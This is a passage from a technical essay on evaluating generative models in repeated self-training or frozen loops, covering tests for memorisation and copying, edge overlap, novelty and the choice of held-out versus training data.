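Another way to decide is to use a second graph of the same kind. In *Growing Better Graphs With Latent-Variable Probabilistic Graph Grammars*, Wang, Weninger and colleagues (2018) point out that a model which memorises the whole source scores perfectly in any comparison with that source. The colleagues include Aguinaga, who invented the Infinity Mirror test with Weninger, so both inventors knew about the problem. The team therefore fit the model to one graph and calculate the probability it gives to another, such as a citation network from a neighbouring field. A model that has only memorised the first graph gives the second a probability of zero.

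For CNRG, the second graph could be a ring of 600 cliques. Building it takes 601 rule applications. The grammar fitted to Clique-Ring has the right rule for all but one of them, yet it gives the graph zero probability. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with their own grammars, so they give each missing rule a tiny probability and then correct the score for it. The corrected scores are comparable only between models that lack the same rules, so they would not rank CNRG and BUGGE fairly.

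### Novelty and overlap

Developers of newer graph generators often check for copying directly. *Efficient and Scalable Graph Generation through Iterative Local Expansion* (2023) reports novelty, the share of generated graphs that differ in structure from every training graph, and uniqueness, the share that differ from each other. It also reports validity, which for planar graphs is the share that are planar. Under the definition in *GraphGen* (2020), a model that generates 100 identical graphs has a uniqueness of 1 percent. *Balancing Symmetry and Efficiency in Graph Flow Matching* (2026) treats a collapse in novelty as the sign that a model has started to memorise.

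On Clique-Ring, 50 graphs from CNRG would score 100 percent for validity, 0 percent for novelty and 2 percent for uniqueness. Erdős–Rényi graphs would score 0 percent for validity and 100 percent for both novelty and uniqueness, so those two scores mean little without validity.

They are also too easy to achieve with large graphs, because moving a single edge usually makes a graph novel. Edge overlap is more useful. It is the number of edges two graphs share, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Tüzen, Langseth and Nørvåg (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Graph Generation via Soft Community Structure*, measured it for models fitted to a single network. These are some of their results for Citeseer, a citation network of 3,327 papers.

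| Model | Overlap with the source | Overlap between two outputs | Triangles relative to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaGess | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| CELL | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Graph autoencoder | 0.23 | 0.75 | 11.6 |
| SCHEMA | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Stochastic block model | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Configuration model | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

SaGess, which runs a diffusion model on pieces of the source and reassembles them, produces nearly the right number of triangles because it copies the source. About 82 percent of the nodes keep almost exactly the same neighbours. The autoencoder shares few edges with the source but produces nearly the same graph every time, which can't be seen from the first column alone. CELL stops training once its overlap with the source reaches a preset level, which determines how much it copies.

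Low overlap alone doesn't show that a model is good. The configuration model, which keeps the degrees and randomises the rest, copies hardly any edges but loses nearly all the triangles. Some overlap is harmless, since any model that preserves communities will reproduce some of the same edges by chance. If the source looks like just another draw from the model, the values in the first two columns should be similar and well below 1, as they are for SCHEMA, Tüzen and colleagues' own model. The measure works only for models that keep the source's nodes, which rules out grammars such as CNRG.

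Tüzen and colleagues cite a proof that models that draw every edge independently can't preserve triangles without copying. To see why in Clique-Ring, we can leave out the ring edges, divide the 2,000 nodes into equal blocks, and join the pairs within each block with whatever probability keeps the total at 3,000 edges.

| Nodes per block | Probability of each edge | Expected triangles | Overlap between two draws |
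|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1,102 | about 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 225 | about 0.04 |

The model reaches 2,000 triangles only when every edge is certain. If a chain of this type keeps its triangles in a sparse, highly clustered network, the evaluator should suspect copying before crediting the model.

### Stable and wrong

Low local drift can count in a model's favour only if cumulative drift is low too. A program that ignores its input and always returns the same stored graph has no local drift from the second round onwards. Real models can come close to this, as when Erdős–Rényi chains lose their triangles in the first round and then barely change.

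Even cumulative drift can mislead if the chain starts from the model's own output. Starting there helps separate the effects of a restricted model family from other causes of drift, but the starting data has already lost whatever the model can't capture. For example, an Erdős–Rényi chain that starts from an Erdős–Rényi graph looks excellent on every statistic.

A falling distance should be interpreted as carefully as a flat one. Hyperedge grammars probably get closer to the source networks over the rounds because their own biases happen to favor graphs that resemble those networks on this particular distance. *Learning Hyperedge Replacement Grammars for Graph Generation* suggests that the grammars may instead improve by gradually finding the right rules, but each later fit used only the previous copy, so it can't have learned anything more about the source. Starting from a network with very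 different graphlets would test the bias explanation, because the distance should then rise.

The choice of statistic can also hide drift completely. If 1,000 points spread evenly between 0 and 1 are replaced by 100 evenly spaced clusters of ten nearly identical points, the variance stays at about 0.083, even though nine tenths of the variety is gone. A measure based on the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour would fall sharply.

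Shi and colleagues found something similar in their retrained image chains. They estimated the entropy of each training set from nearest-neighbour distances, and it had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance between the next model's images and their nearest training images. Variance was much more weakly related to that distance, so an evaluator who tracked only variance could have missed the change that led these models to copy their training images.

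### Familiar data stay put

In a frozen loop, stability can depend on whether the starting sample was in the training data. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak ran such loops on image generators and language models. Training samples stayed relatively close to where they started, while held-out samples lost their specific details within a few rounds.

Their most controlled experiment used small diffusion models with identical architectures. They trained these from scratch on 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, so that only the size of the training set determined how much each model memorised. In every round, they added noise to an image and had the frozen model remove it. After 40 rounds, training images were on average about 10 units of pixel distance from their starting point, almost regardless of the size of the training set. Held-out images were 1.5 to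 2 times as far from theirs. For every training-set size, more than 90 percent of the held-out images ended up closer to the training images than they had been at the start.

Łapacz and Pawlak explain this with peaks in the model's probability density. If a model has memorised an image, there is a sharp peak at that image, and removing noise pulls nearby images back towards it. Let s be the strength of the added noise and m the sharpness of the peak. Under their assumptions, the expected distance from the peak follows

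next distance ≤ (1 − s²m) × current distance + ε,

where ε covers the noise and the model's errors. With s²m = 0.2 and ε = 1, an image that starts at the peak is at most 1 unit away after one round, 3.4 after five and 5 in the long run. Its cumulative drift rises and levels off, just as it would for a model that treats all data well. A held-out image has no peak of its own, so it moves to wherever the model puts its probability. The theory assumes that memorised images have such peaks and does not derive them from training.

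The difference also appears in large models and whole sets of samples. Łapacz and Pawlak measured the FID between the starting set of images and the set in each round. It rose more slowly for training images in all eight models in this comparison. In VAR, a family that generates images from coarse to fine, the gap in FID grew from about 0.6 for a model with 600 million parameters to 3.4 for one with 2.1 billion. In another family, model size had little effect on the gap.

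Another experiment shows that the models return to particular images, not just to the right class. The researchers covered 60 percent of an image, ran the loop, and checked whether the result resembled the original more than any of ten other images of the same class. It did for 31 percent of training images and 7 percent of held-out ones, compared with the 9 percent expected from guessing.

For language models, each round continued the text and dropped its oldest part, until none of the original remained. The average word probabilities again changed more slowly when the text came from the training data. This evidence is somewhat weaker, because the benchmark's held-out texts were chosen to share few word sequences with the training data. They may be unusual in other ways, which could account for part of the difference in speed.

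### Where to start the chain

Drift measured on training data understates drift on new data. In the small diffusion models, training images moved between half and two thirds as far as held-out images. A report on a frozen loop therefore has to state whether the source was in the model's training data. Some earlier studies avoided this problem. Vats and colleagues started their frozen digit chain from test digits, and Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote their own texts on sweeteners. A chain that starts from a famous novel or a widely copied photograph is much harder to interpret.

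Held-out data are better for finding out what a model does to data in general. A second set of chains, started from training data, then shows how much memorisation contributes. If the developer has not disclosed the training data, the evaluator can use material created after the model's release, though new material may also differ in topic or style.

Retrained loops need a different test for copying, because the first model always trains on the source. The evaluator can split the source randomly into two equal parts, start the chain from one, and measure cumulative drift from both. If the generated data stay much closer to the part used for training, the model has copied from it. When the source is a single network, Wang and colleagues suggest splitting it into parts that share no nodes, although this removes the edges between them.

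### Measurements to report with a stable chain

| Measurement | Result in the model's favour | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative drift from real data, including round one | Close to what chance alone would produce | The model lost the structure immediately |
| Chains from two different sources | Each stays near its own source | The model largely ignores its input |
| Spread between chains | Similar to the spread between real datasets of the same kind | Copying, if the spread is much smaller |
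| Distance to held-out data | About the same as to the training data | Memorisation |
| Overlap with the source, or distance to the nearest training example | No closer than a fresh real sample would be | Copying |
| Distances between outputs | About the same as in real data | Loss of variety |
| A statistic that the model does not preserve by construction | Also stable | Drift that the other statistics missed |

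Sikdar and colleagues did not test their two best performers, CNRG and the stochastic block model, on held-out graphs or check how much the models' copies of real networks overlap with the originals. The block model is easier to check because it can keep the original nodes, and its low overlap on Citeseer suggests that it would pass. For CNRG, the damaged Clique-Ring would be an easy first test.
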